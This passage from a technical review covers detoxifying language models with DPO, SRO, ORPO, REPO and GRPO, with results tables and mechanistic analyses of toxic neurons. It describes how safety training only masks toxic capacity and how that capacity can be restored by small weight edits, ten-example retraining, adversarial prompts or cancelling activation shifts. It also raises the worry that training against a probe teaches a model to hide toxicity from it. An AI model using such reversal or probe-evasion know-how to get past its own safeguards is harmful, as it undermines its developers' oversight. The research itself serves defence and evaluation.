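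Pipano and colleagues propose a loss called SquaredPO, which divides β by the ratio of each text's current probability to its original one. If the chosen text's probability stays the same and the rejected text's log-probability falls by 3, the margin at β = 0.1 is about 6, compared with 0.3 in DPO. The loss is then close to zero, so further training on the pair has little effect on either text's probability. In their tests on summarising Reddit posts with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed competitively with DPO.

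Comparisons of DPO's variants give little reason to expect large gains from changing the loss. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared plain DPO with 19 alternatives on school mathematics, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and five runs of each. None was significantly better than DPO after correcting for the number of comparisons. However, the best alternative averaged 53.9% against DPO's 49.8%, so the study may have missed a real improvement. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that IPO and three other variants did not consistently beat DPO at writing product reviews. Neither comparison measured toxicity, and a variant could preserve meaning better without scoring higher in mathematics.

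### Where the pairs come from

In the standard procedure, the reference model generates two outputs for each input and people mark the better one. For detoxification, researchers often replace the people with a classifier. They sample several outputs, then use the least toxic as the chosen text and the most toxic as the rejected one. This costs less than human labeling, and the model could plausibly produce both texts. But the classifier ranks outputs only by toxicity, so a reply that ignores the input can be chosen over a relevant one that is slightly rude.

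Ranking also produces a pair even when the samples offer no useful comparison. If all five samples are harmless, the two texts in the pair differ only slightly in toxicity score, and that difference may be mostly noise. If all five are abusive, the chosen text is abusive too. Arif and colleagues therefore keep a pair only if the toxicity scores differ by more than a set amount and the chosen text's score is below a limit. Their chosen texts come from a safer model and their rejected texts from the model they want to improve. They also train the model on the safer model's outputs before using DPO, because DPO alone made the model safer but damaged the quality of its text.

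Another approach is to generate the toxic text deliberately. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-2 sentences from Wikipedia and used its ordinary continuations as the chosen text. To produce the rejected text, they used a technique called PPLM to shift the model's internal activations during generation, in a direction set by a toxicity probe. This gave them 24,576 pairs, although training converged after about 6,000. Because the chosen texts are what GPT-2 would have written anyway, the pairs put little pressure on the model to change its ordinary language. However, they contain no original message, so they don't train the model to preserve the meaning of one.

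Human rewrites do contain such a message. ParaDetox is a large collection of toxic sentences with rewrites by crowdworkers. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) describes the three steps used to produce ParaDetox: writing a paraphrase, checking that it kept the content, and checking that it was no longer toxic. The rewrite can serve as the chosen text and the toxic original as the rejected one. The reference model may assign low probability to chosen texts written by people. In such cases, Rafailov and colleagues recommend training it on the chosen texts before DPO starts.

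Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, had models write both texts in each pair. As a model continued a prompt, it checked each new word against its own list of warning words. When one appeared, the same model judged whether the sentence was toxic and, if so, rewrote it. The rewrite became the chosen text and the original the rejected one. They then compared DPO on these pairs with DPO on ParaDetox and on pairs from DetoxLLM, whose creators generated the data with ChatGPT. The table gives the share of continuations that Perspective API scored as toxic.

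| Model (instruction-tuned) | Before DPO | ParaDetox pairs | DetoxLLM pairs | Model's own rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.3% | 30.1% | 28.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.7% | 16.3% | 17.2% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.1% | 33.6% | 30.7% | 13.7% |

Training on the models' own rewrites reduced toxicity most, but part of the advantage may come from the prompts. These pairs and the test both used prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit hate speech, while the other two sets of pairs came from other sources. The advantage was largest for Qwen, but its perplexity also rose from 2.1 to 4.8. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not fall for any model trained on its own rewrites.

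The pairs that reduced toxicity most were not the ones that best preserved meaning. Zhang and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.93 between the two texts in the ParaDetox pairs, and 0.79 for pairs with rewrites by Llama-3.2-3B. The test measured how the model continued text, so it could not penalise this difference in similarity.

### What a pair can teach about meaning

A toxic text and a perfect human rewrite of it have the same meaning and differ mostly in tone, so training on the pair doesn't teach the policy that a pleasant but irrelevant sentence is a bad answer. Teaching that requires pairs in which the rejected text is harmless but unfaithful, such as a polite version that drops half of a complaint. A ranking by toxicity alone cannot identify such a text as the worse one.

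People consider both toxicity and meaning when they choose between rewrites. In *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (2026), annotators compared rewrites made with and without guidance about which parts of the text were toxic. In 574 of the 1,581 judgements that expressed a preference (36%), the main reason was that the preferred rewrite kept the meaning or avoided changing too much. The most common reason for preferring the unguided rewrite was that the guided one was still too toxic. A label based only on toxicity would capture only the second of these reasons.

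Toxicity can fall even as text quality gets worse, and Arif and colleagues report an extreme example. They trained a prefix to reduce gender bias in Llama-2-7B, then tested it on prompts that tend to elicit abuse. Average maximum toxicity fell from 0.84 to 0.05, compared with 0.41 for their toxicity prefix. But text quality deteriorated sharply, and they warn against treating the low score as a real improvement.

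### Classifier labels and probe labels on Gemma-3-1B

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested the sampling and ranking method on Gemma-3-1B, a 1-billion-parameter Google model. They used the version without safety training because the instruction-tuned version produced hardly any toxic responses. The prompts asked the model to respond to toxic comments from Civil Comments, a collection of online discussions.

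The model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 prompts. A toxicity classifier based on RoBERTa, an older language model, scored them. For each prompt, the least toxic response became the chosen text and the most toxic became the rejected text. The researchers used 70% of the pairs for training, with β = 0.1. On 100 new prompts, the share of toxic responses fell from 0.23 to 0.11.

They also tested whether a probe could replace the classifier. A probe reads the model's internal activations instead of its text, so it might help with behaviour that is hard to detect in the output, such as deception. Toxicity was a convenient test case, and they did not expect the probe to do better than the classifier. They trained each probe on 500 of the model's responses, using the classifier's labels. They then repeated the ranking with one probe and with the average of ten.

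They used two more kinds of probe to test whether toxicity was still detectable inside the trained models. Held-out probes were trained before DPO but not used in it, and retrained probes were trained on the model's activations after DPO. The table gives each probe's AUC, the probability that it scores a random toxic response above a random harmless one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

| Source of the labels | Toxicity rate | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes | Perplexity on toxic comments | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
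|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.11 | 0.866 | 0.770 | 41.78 | 37.18 |
| One probe | 0.14 | 0.938 | 0.926 | 41.35 | 37.03 |
| Ten probes | 0.15 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 41.42 | 36.91 |

Perplexity on the toxic comments rose slightly in all three cases, from about 39 before training, while perplexity on Wikipedia stayed around 37. By these measures, DPO did little damage to the model's general language ability. Supervised fine-tuning on the toxic comments, by contrast, raised the toxicity rate from 0.22 to 0.38, and a penalty based on the probe's score only reduced this to 0.35.

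The researchers were surprised that probes worked better after probe-labelled DPO than after classifier-labelled DPO, because they had worried that training against a probe would teach the model to hide toxicity from it. They hypothesize that when a probe chooses the pairs, the model has to keep the internal features that distinguish chosen from rejected responses. They could not tell whether the model had stopped representing toxic content or only stopped expressing it.

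These results come from one training run per condition, and the researchers describe their measurements as noisy. The main result is a fall from 23 to 11 toxic responses on 100 test prompts. Treating the two sets of responses as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval for the fall of roughly 2 to 22 percentage points. The classifier and the single probe differ by only three responses, too few to establish which is better.

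The same classifier labelled the training pairs and evaluated the test responses, so some of the improvement may reflect its errors, such as abuse it fails to recognise. The probes also depend on this classifier, because it labelled their training data. Wehner and Fritz could have checked the responses with a second classifier or human annotators. They also did not measure whether the responses still addressed the comments, and neither perplexity score would show whether the responses had become evasive.

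Many of the pairs may have carried little information. If sampled responses are toxic 23% of the time, at least 27% of prompts should yield five harmless responses. Wehner and Fritz do not describe filtering out these prompts. Requiring a minimum difference in toxicity between paired responses, as Arif and colleagues do, would remove many of these pairs.

### When the classifier gives no pair

A yes-or-no toxicity classifier also cannot always rank a toxic sentence against its rewrite. If the rewrite is non-toxic, it becomes the chosen text and the input becomes the rejected one. But if the rewrite is still toxic, both texts get the same label, so neither is preferred. Xie, Li and Zhu (2024), in *Learning from Response not Preference*, call this the problem of incomplete preference. A classifier that gives graded scores could still rank the two texts, but an abusive rewrite might then become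 the chosen text because the input was worse.

Their remedy, Stackelberg response optimisation (SRO), uses a different loss for each outcome. (The name comes from a type of game in which one player moves first and the other responds. Here the rewriter moves first and the classifier responds.) When a rewrite y of the input x passes, the loss is the ordinary DPO loss with y as the chosen text and x as the rejected one. When it fails, the loss is

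−log σ( −β · log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] )

which only makes the failed rewrite less likely. The method therefore needs toxic sentences and a classifier, but no human rewrites.

Xie and colleagues applied SRO to a T5 language model that could already paraphrase. They also trained versions that left out parts of the method, and versions in which the classifier passed or failed some rewrites regardless of their content. They calculated J by multiplying the three average scores, so their values can't be compared with a J calculated sentence by sentence.

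| System | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRO | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Failed rewrites left out | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Successful rewrites not paired with the input | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| 10% of rewrites pass automatically | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| 10% of rewrites fail automatically | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| Human rewrites | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.66 |

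SRO matched the human rewrites on J. Its rewrites were more similar to the input but removed toxicity less successfully. Learning from failures raised J from 0.51 to 0.66. Most of what the model learned seems to have come from contrasting a clean rewrite with the toxic input, since J was only 0.20 when the loss simply made successful rewrites more likely.

That contrast discourages copying, since the rejected text is the input itself. But an exact copy also has the highest possible similarity to the input, so the loss pushes the policy away from it without specifying which parts to keep. Faithfulness has to come from the paraphrasing model that SRO starts from. Its rewrites often keep the topic but weaken the opinion. For example, it turned a crude dismissal of a whole article into "This whole article is not that good", which a critic of the article might not accept as a fair version.

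The method was also very sensitive to classifier errors. J fell from 0.66 to 0.38 when 10% of rewrites were passed automatically, and to 0.30 when 10% were failed automatically. Wrongly failed rewrites also reduced similarity more, to 0.67. This is plausible because the loss for a failed rewrite pushes the policy away from that rewrite without pushing it towards a better one. Raising the share of automatic passes from 10% to 70% lowered J only from 0.38 to 0.26. Xie and colleagues report one result for each setting, so repeated runs would be needed to confirm the steep initial fall. Their unaltered classifier was 98.6% accurate on comments from the dataset it was trained on, but it may make more mistakes on a model's rewrites.

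### SmurfCat and ORPO

A preference pair can reflect how well a rewrite preserves meaning if the score used for ranking measures it. In *SmurfCat at PAN 2024 TextDetox*, Rykov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2024) ranked rewrites with such a score for the shared task. They first fine-tuned mT0-XL, a multilingual model with 3.7 billion parameters, on 74,900 pairs of toxic sentences and rewrites. More than half of the pairs were machine translations that had passed checks on similarity and toxicity.

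They then used odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which, unlike DPO, needs no reference model. Its loss has two parts:

−log p(y⁺ | x) − λ · log σ( log[ odds(y⁺ | x) / odds(y⁻ | x) ] )

Here p is a text's probability averaged over its tokens, and the odds are p / (1 − p). The first part is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen text, which gives case B of the earlier example a higher loss than case A. The second part compares the chosen and rejected texts much as DPO does. Leaving out the reference model saves memory, but it removes the explicit comparison with the model's starting point.

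To make the pairs, the team generated ten candidate rewrites of each toxic sentence and kept the five most likely. They multiplied each candidate's LaBSE similarity to the input by its non-toxicity score. The candidate with the highest product became the chosen text, and the others became rejected texts. One input demanded the name of a store and crudely told the other person to go away. The chosen rewrite kept both parts, while a rejected one kept only the request for the name. Both rewrites were polite, so this pair teaches the policy to preserve content.

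Other examples are less convincing. For an input expressing the hope that Turks are not "dumb enough" to do something, the chosen rewrite states as fact that they are not naive enough. The rejected one keeps the hope, although it misspells the word. In another pair, the chosen rewrite changes a person's name from Nat to Nate, and the rejected one does not. LaBSE similarity evidently misses some small changes in meaning.

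ORPO raised the system's average J over nine languages from 0.515 to 0.523, and its English score from 0.593 to 0.602. With these scores, the system came first in the automatic evaluation. They are now mainly of historical interest, because the 2025 competition changed all three parts of J. They are also weak evidence for ORPO, because the team made its preference pairs from the test set's toxic inputs, though not from the human rewrites, and ranked them with the same kinds of model that the organisers used for scoring. In the human evaluation, the system came second with 0.74, against 0.77 for the winner and 0.85 for the human rewrites. The annotators did not rate the version without ORPO, so it is unknown whether people would have noticed the difference.

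## What DPO changes inside the model

The DPO loss depends only on how probable the model makes the texts in each pair, so a falling loss does not show what has changed inside the network. Training could destroy the model's ability to write abuse, or leave that ability in place and make abuse less likely. To find out which, researchers compare the model's internal activity before and after training, nearly always on the continuation task.

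### The residual stream, neurons and probes

The models in these studies are transformers, which turn each token of their input into a vector and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer calculates an update and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model compares the residual stream with an output vector for every token in its vocabulary, and the closest matches get the highest probability of coming next.

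Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. The MLP consists of neurons, and each neuron has a key vector k and a value vector v. For a residual stream x, the MLP adds

MLP(x) = Σ mᵢ vᵢ, where mᵢ = g(kᵢ · x)

The dot product kᵢ · x measures how well the residual stream matches the neuron's key. The function g converts this number into the neuron's activation, mᵢ. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns most negative numbers into small negative ones. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same value vector, and the text determines only the multiple. (Llama, Gemma and Mistral models calculate the activation in a slightly more complicated way, but the sum has the same form.) GPT-2 medium, the 355-million-parameter model that Lee and colleagues studied, has 24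 layers of 4,096 neurons, or 98,304 in all.

A value vector promotes some tokens over others. Adding a value vector v with activation m to the residual stream multiplies a token's weight in the next-token prediction by exp(m · e · v), where e is the token's output vector. With an activation of 4 and a dot product e · v of 0.5, the weight rises by a factor of exp(2), about 7.4. Some value vectors in GPT-2 promote swear words most strongly, while others promote milder terms of abuse, such as "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

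Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe to find such vectors systematically. They ran GPT-2 on a public collection of 561,808 comments that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic, and averaged the last layer's residual stream over each comment. The probe is a vector w, fitted so that its dot product with this average predicts the label. It correctly labelled 94% of the comments held back for testing. The further a text's average lies along w, the more likely the probe is to label the text toxic, so w serves as a toxicity direction. The researchers then picked the 128 neurons whose value vectors pointed most nearly in the direction of w, and called these value vectors toxic.

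### Toxic neurons that remain but activate less

Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 with DPO on their pairs of ordinary and toxic continuations. They also subtracted a toxicity vector from the last layer of GPT-2 without DPO training as it generated text, scaling the vector so that perplexity would be close to the DPO model's. The table shows average Perspective API toxicity on 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit extreme abuse, with perplexity and token-overlap F1 measured on Wikipedia text.

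| GPT-2 medium | Toxicity | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.453 | 21.7 | 0.193 |
| Subtracting one toxic value vector | 0.305 | 23.3 | 0.192 |
| Subtracting the probe's direction | 0.245 | 23.6 | 0.193 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 | 0.195 |

DPO more than halved toxicity, and subtracting a single direction achieved most of that reduction. The subtraction result is also some evidence that the direction influences what the model writes, which a probe's accuracy alone cannot show.

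DPO hardly changed the model's weights. Each set of parameters, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its counterpart before training. But on the same prompts, the neurons with the most toxic value vectors had lower average activations. DPO had shifted the residual stream by a fairly consistent amount, which Lee and colleagues call an offset, and the shifted stream matched these neurons' keys less closely.

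The offset comes from many small changes in earlier layers. Most value vectors moved in the direction opposite to the offset, but most neurons are inactive on any given text, which in GPT-2 means that their activations are slightly negative. Multiplying a value vector's change by a negative activation reverses its direction, so the change adds to the offset. To use invented numbers, if a neuron has an activation of −0.1 and training moves its value vector by 0.02 against the offset, the neuron adds 0.002 in the direction of the offset, and 2,000 such neurons together add 4.

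Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty causes this spreading. In earlier work, fine-tuning without the penalty mainly changed the late layers. This comparison is weak support because the earlier work differed in another way, by using synthetic tasks, and because the DPO loss does not enforce the penalty on texts outside the training pairs.

Traces of toxicity remain in the model's output probabilities after DPO. The swear word that had followed "Holy" before DPO was still among the five most probable next tokens. For "You are such a piece of", it was third, behind "work" and "art". The word would never appear in these places if a program always chose the most probable token, but it sometimes would if the program sampled from the distribution.

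The effect was also reversible. The researchers brought toxicity back to 0.458, about where it had started, by making a small adjustment to existing weights without retraining. Perplexity stayed at its post-DPO level. This confirms that the toxic neurons still work and that reactivating them is enough to restore toxic output, but it does not show that suppressing them was the main way DPO removed toxicity.

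### Testing the explanation on four models

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested that step directly. They trained GPT-2 medium, Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on Lee and colleagues' pairs, then used activation patching, which runs the original model but overwrites the activations of chosen neurons with the values they have after DPO. If those neurons account for DPO's effect, the patched model should be about as harmless as the trained one.

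They first patched the 256 neurons in each model whose value vectors were closest to the toxicity direction. This reproduced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3.1% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. So the original explanation accounts for a minority of the effect even in GPT-2, the model it was based on, and for very little in Llama and Gemma.

To find the rest, they calculated how far each neuron had moved along the toxicity direction:

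Δᵢ = ( mᵢ vᵢ before DPO − mᵢ vᵢ after DPO ) · w / ‖w‖

A positive Δᵢ means that the neuron writes less toxicity into the residual stream after DPO. Only 52% to 58% of neurons had a positive value, depending on the model, and the others wrote more toxicity than before. The fall in toxicity was the net result of many small changes in both directions.

Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that had helped reduce toxicity into four groups, based on the direction of their value vectors and whether their activations before DPO were positive or negative. Toxic-aligned neurons have value vectors that point along the toxicity direction, and anti-toxic ones have value vectors that point away from it. A negative activation reverses a neuron's effect.

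| Group | Value vector | Activation before DPO | Effect before DPO | Change in activation | Share in Llama | Share in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP | Toxic-aligned | Positive | Adds toxicity | Falls | 25% | 7% |
| TN | Toxic-aligned | Negative | Reduces toxicity | Falls further below zero | 24% | 39% |
| AP | Anti-toxic | Positive | Reduces toxicity | Rises | 25% | 3% |
| AN | Anti-toxic | Negative | Adds toxicity | Rises towards zero | 26% | 51% |

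Lee and colleagues considered only the TP group. GPT-2's shares are uneven because 87% of its neurons have negative activations on these prompts, compared with about half in the larger models.

The pattern in the "change in activation" column largely follows from how the groups are defined. They contain only neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell. Since the value vectors barely changed, a toxic-aligned neuron can qualify only if its activation fell, and an anti-toxic one only if its activation rose. Across all neurons, Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation between the change in activation and alignment with the toxicity direction, and they describe the changes as largely random. The evidence that these neurons matter comes from patching them.

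The next table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The toxicity scores come from Detoxify, so they are not comparable with the Perspective scores above. Yang and colleagues report the logarithm of perplexity, but the table shows ordinary perplexity, converted from their figures.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Toxicity | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.496 | 7.0 | 0.225 |
| After DPO | 0.241 | 14.7 | 0.221 |
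| Patching the 256 most toxic-aligned neurons | 0.488 | 7.0 | 0.225 |
| Patching TP | 0.488 | 7.0 | 0.223 |
| Patching TP and AN | 0.465 | 7.0 | 0.221 |
| Patching TP, AN and TN | 0.391 | 7.0 | 0.208 |
| Patching all four groups | 0.278 | 7.0 | 0.207 |
| Subtracting the probe's direction | 0.335 | 15.2 | 0.187 |
| Editing 55% of neurons | 0.241 | 7.1 | 0.196 |

Patching all four groups reproduced 85% of DPO's effect in Llama. In GPT-2 and Mistral, it reduced toxicity more than DPO did, probably because it left out the neurons that DPO had shifted toward toxicity. Patching only those neurons raised toxicity in every model. Adding AP last produced the largest single drop, but the groups interact, so adding it first might have produced a smaller one. Patching is also cruder than DPO because it sets each neuron to its average activation after training, regardless of the prompt.

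Patching half of a network's neurons unsurprisingly reproduces much of what training did, because the group is so large. It is more useful to know that no small set of neurons is responsible, at least in the larger models. Yang and colleagues infer that DPO only thinly masks the capacity for abuse, and that a small disturbance anywhere in the network could bring it back. Lee and colleagues' reversal fits this view, but they targeted specific neurons in one small model, so they did not test whether disturbances elsewhere would do the same.

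### Reducing toxicity without training

If DPO works through many small changes in activation, it should be possible to make such changes directly. In each group, Yang and colleagues selected the 55% of neurons most closely aligned with the toxicity direction. They then changed each of these neurons' activations by 1% as the model generated text, in the direction that reduces toxicity. This method needs a probe, but no preference pairs or weight changes.

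The edited Llama model was exactly as toxic as the DPO model, at 0.241, and its perplexity barely rose. But its F1 fell 13%, from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 2% for DPO. Editing 80% of the neurons cut toxicity to 0.045 and F1 to 0.186. In the other three models, editing 55% gave lower toxicity than DPO, again with lower F1. Unlike perplexity, F1 depends on what the model itself writes, so its fall is a worry for anyone concerned with meaning, although Yang and colleagues describe it as slight.

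They could also get a toxicity direction without the probe, by averaging the vectors of five swear words and subtracting the average for "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". Editing 60% of Llama's neurons based on this direction gave a toxicity of 0.258. A direction built from five swear words presumably captures swearing better than polite contempt, and a probe trained on labelled comments has a milder form of the same problem. The probe and Detoxify were both trained on Jigsaw data, so the evaluation may miss the same kinds of toxicity as the probe.

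### Whether toxicity has a single direction

All of these results depend on treating toxicity as one direction in the last layer. Some evidence suggests that DPO does act along a single direction there. In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on two general preference datasets and recorded how DPO shifted the final residual stream on new prompts. The shifts were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities to their average mostly above 0.9. Subtracting the average shift brought the model's behaviour close to what it had been before DPO. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' findings, because hundreds of thousands of small contributions can add up to one consistent shift.

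Raina and colleagues also argue that DPO must produce a common direction. For a single next token, the loss pushes the final residual stream along the difference between the chosen token's output vector and the rejected token's. But, as *MetaSteer* (2026) points out, this does not imply a common direction across examples, because the two tokens vary from one example to the next. The parallel shifts are therefore an empirical finding from one kind of model and data, and might not appear in other models. Their conclusion that DPO teaches models to behave well without believing in the values behind the behaviour might not generalise either. Their experiments measured activations and outputs, and it is unclear what result would have counted as belief.

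In one experiment, they pushed the original model along the direction instead of training it. Toxicity fell at first, but pushing further reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the reference responses, and the answers drifted away from what the prompt had asked for.

Toxicity itself seems more complex than DPO's shift. Yang and colleagues tried describing toxicity in GPT-2 with three directions, which corresponded roughly to swear words, milder insults and sexual terms. About three quarters of the value vectors pointed towards toxicity on at least one direction and away from it on another. The four groups cannot be defined consistently for such vectors, so the researchers kept to a single direction.

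The direction also varies with depth. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, trained separate probes at different layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Most pairs of probes from different layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5, although probes from late layers were more similar to each other. A probe from the last layer is therefore a poor guide to how early layers represent toxicity, and it may exaggerate the importance of late layers. When Atil and colleagues trained models to suppress toxicity along these directions, targeting one or two layers had little effect, and targeting three or more usually worked better.

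Yang and colleagues' more basic doubt about toxic neurons was that a single neuron may not stand for a single concept. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) makes this less of a concern. It examined what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. So it may be reasonable to call a neuron toxic. The patching results still stand, because a neuron can have a clear meaning and explain little of what DPO does.

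### Erasing the features instead of avoiding them

If DPO leaves the capacity for abuse in place, a different use of the same pairs might remove it. Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, propose a method called REPO, which tries to make toxic and benign text indistinguishable inside the model. They attach a small classifier, the discriminator, to the last layer. For each token, it has to tell from the residual stream whether the token belongs to a toxic continuation or a benign one. The language model trains at the same time to make the discriminator fail. Its objective is

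minimise α · L_retain − (1 − α) · L_disc

L_disc is the discriminator's prediction error, averaged over the tokens of both continuations. The discriminator is trained to reduce this error, and the minus sign means the language model is trained to increase it. L_retain is the KL divergence between the reference model's next-token probabilities and the policy's, averaged over the tokens of the benign continuation. Without L_retain, the model could defeat the discriminator by making its internal states useless for everything. The number α sets the balance between the two terms.

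Next-token probabilities depend only on the final residual stream. If that stream looks the same after toxic words as after benign ones, the model should continue both in the same way, with no signal that it has begun an abusive passage. DPO changes the probabilities of toxic and benign continuations but can leave their internal representations far apart. Wehner and Fritz found that retrained probes could still detect toxicity after DPO on Gemma-3-1B.

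Sepahvand and colleagues compared the two methods on GPT-2 medium and Gemma-2B, using the same 1,199 prompts as Lee and colleagues. They then tried to restore the toxicity in three ways: retraining on ten toxic examples, searching for prompts that push the model's internal state back towards the original, and cancelling the average shift that training had caused. The table gives average toxicity scores from Perspective API.

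| | GPT-2, DPO | GPT-2, REPO | Gemma-2B, DPO | Gemma-2B, REPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| After training | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.244 | 0.215 |
| After retraining on ten toxic examples | 0.357 | 0.294 | 0.304 | 0.257 |
| With adversarial prompts | 0.660 | 0.208 | 0.269 | 0.217 |
| After cancelling the shift | 0.315 | 0.308 | 0.248 | 0.217 |

REPO's advantage over DPO is small in ordinary use but much larger against adversarial prompts on GPT-2, where the DPO model became more toxic than it was before training. After relearning from ten examples, the DPO version of GPT-2 regained 46% of the toxicity that training had removed, and the REPO version regained 29%. For Gemma, the figures were 25% and 15%. REPO makes toxicity harder to relearn, but it presumably doesn't delete the capacity, since some of the toxicity returns after only ten examples. On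 GPT-2, the two methods performed almost equally when the shift was cancelled.

REPO did little harm to general language ability. On GPT-2 small, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 28.0 to 28.2 and F1 stayed at 0.193, while toxicity fell from 0.512 to 0.191. The original Gemma-2B scored 41.8% on MMLU, and the DPO and REPO versions each scored 42.2%. Judging each token separately seems to matter, since when the discriminator received averages over several tokens, the changes spread to neighbouring harmless words and the balance between toxicity and language quality got worse.

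Sepahvand and colleagues also found that REPO changes the weights more than DPO does, especially from the middle of the network onwards, and they link this to REPO's resistance to relearning. But REPO's learning rate was five times DPO's on both GPT-2 medium and Gemma-2B, so some of the difference may come from larger training steps rather than the objective. A DPO run with the same learning rate, or with a lower β, would have helped separate these two causes.

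Both models are small and had no safety training, and the researchers used neither human judges nor a second toxicity classifier. They argue that changes in the network's internals are stronger evidence than any classifier's score. Other work on unlearning gives some reason for caution about that argument. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested public models that various methods had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Toxicity may behave differently because it is more a way of writing than a store of facts.

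### What this implies for meaning

DPO's changes are small and widely spread, which may explain why a model keeps its general ability. Because training leaves the network almost unchanged, it can still do most of what it could do before, including produce abusive text. Yang and colleagues suggest that shallow safety may be unavoidable if language quality is to be preserved. REPO is evidence against a strict version of this claim, because it made larger changes to the weights and still left perplexity on ordinary text almost unchanged.

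The size of the changes also doesn't reliably predict how much ability survives. Among Yang and colleagues' four models, Llama had the smallest average change in activation, 0.66%, but its perplexity more than doubled. Mistral had the largest, 16.7%, and its perplexity rose by 28%. Llama's loss may have come from changes that did nothing to reduce toxicity. Patching only the neurons that had moved the wrong way raised its perplexity to 14.0, nearly the DPO level, while patching the helpful ones left it unchanged. General ability survived in these experiments partly because Yang and colleagues added a separate KL penalty to their DPO training and tuned its strength for each model to keep perplexity and F1 near their original values.

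DPO leaves the representation of toxicity in place, which may be an advantage for rewriting. To clean up an abusive sentence while preserving its stance, a rewriter needs some internal information about how hostile the sentence was and towards whom. REPO is designed to remove this kind of information. After REPO training, GPT-2 small's perplexity on toxic continuations rose from 18.1 to 70.8, which is the intended effect in a model that continues text. In a rewriter, the same training could make the model process the input less accurately, and so produce a blander or less accurate rewrite. None of these studies tested rewriting, so this is a prediction. An experiment could test it by training one copy of a rewriter with DPO and another with REPO, both on ParaDetox, then asking people whether each output still expresses the original complaint.

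## How GRPO trains a rewriter on groups of its own outputs

Unlike DPO, GRPO needs no preference pairs collected in advance. It needs only toxic sentences and a reward function, because the model generates its own groups of rewrites during training. GRPO compares each rewrite's reward only with the rewards of others in its group, so whether training makes a rewrite more likely depends partly on what else the model generated.

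### One training step

Each training step starts with a batch of toxic sentences. For each sentence x, the sampling policy, π_old, writes a group of G rewrites. This policy is always a recent version of the model being trained, unlike the reference model, π₀, which is frozen.

The reward function gives the i-th rewrite a reward rᵢ, and GRPO converts the rewards into advantages:

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

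A rewrite that scores above the group's average has a positive advantage, and the update makes it more likely. Every token in a rewrite has the same advantage, so if a rewrite contains one bad word and nine good ones, the update makes all ten more likely or all ten less likely.

To limit the size of the update, GRPO tracks how much each token's probability has changed since sampling:

ρ = π(token) / π_old(token)

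Both probabilities depend on the input and on the rewrite's earlier tokens. GRPO then maximises

min( ρ · Aᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ ) − β · D

averaged over each rewrite's tokens and then over the group. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the allowed range with the nearest limit. Suppose that ε is 0.2, a common choice, and that a token had a probability of 0.30 at sampling. If its advantage is positive, raising the probability above 0.36 brings no further gain. If its advantage is negative, lowering it below 0.24 brings none either. In the next step, the policy writes new rewrites and ρ starts again from 1, so the token can move further.

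D is the KL penalty for one token:

D = π₀/π − log(π₀/π) − 1

GRPO's penalty for each token is π₀/π + log(π/π₀) − 1, where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give the token. The penalty is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. Averaged over tokens sampled from the policy, π₀/π is 1, which cancels the −1 and leaves the average of log(π/π₀), the KL divergence. Clipping only limits how far the policy moves within a step, but the penalty pulls it back towards its starting point however many steps it has taken.

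Yu and colleagues instead write both the clipping and the penalty with a single ratio, π/π₀. Taken literally, their clipping would stop the reward from raising a token's probability more than slightly above its value in the reference model at any point in training. Their penalty also inverts the ratio. For a token that has become ten times as likely as in the reference model, the standard penalty is 1.4 and theirs is 6.7. They describe their penalty as an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence, but only the standard penalty is unbiased.

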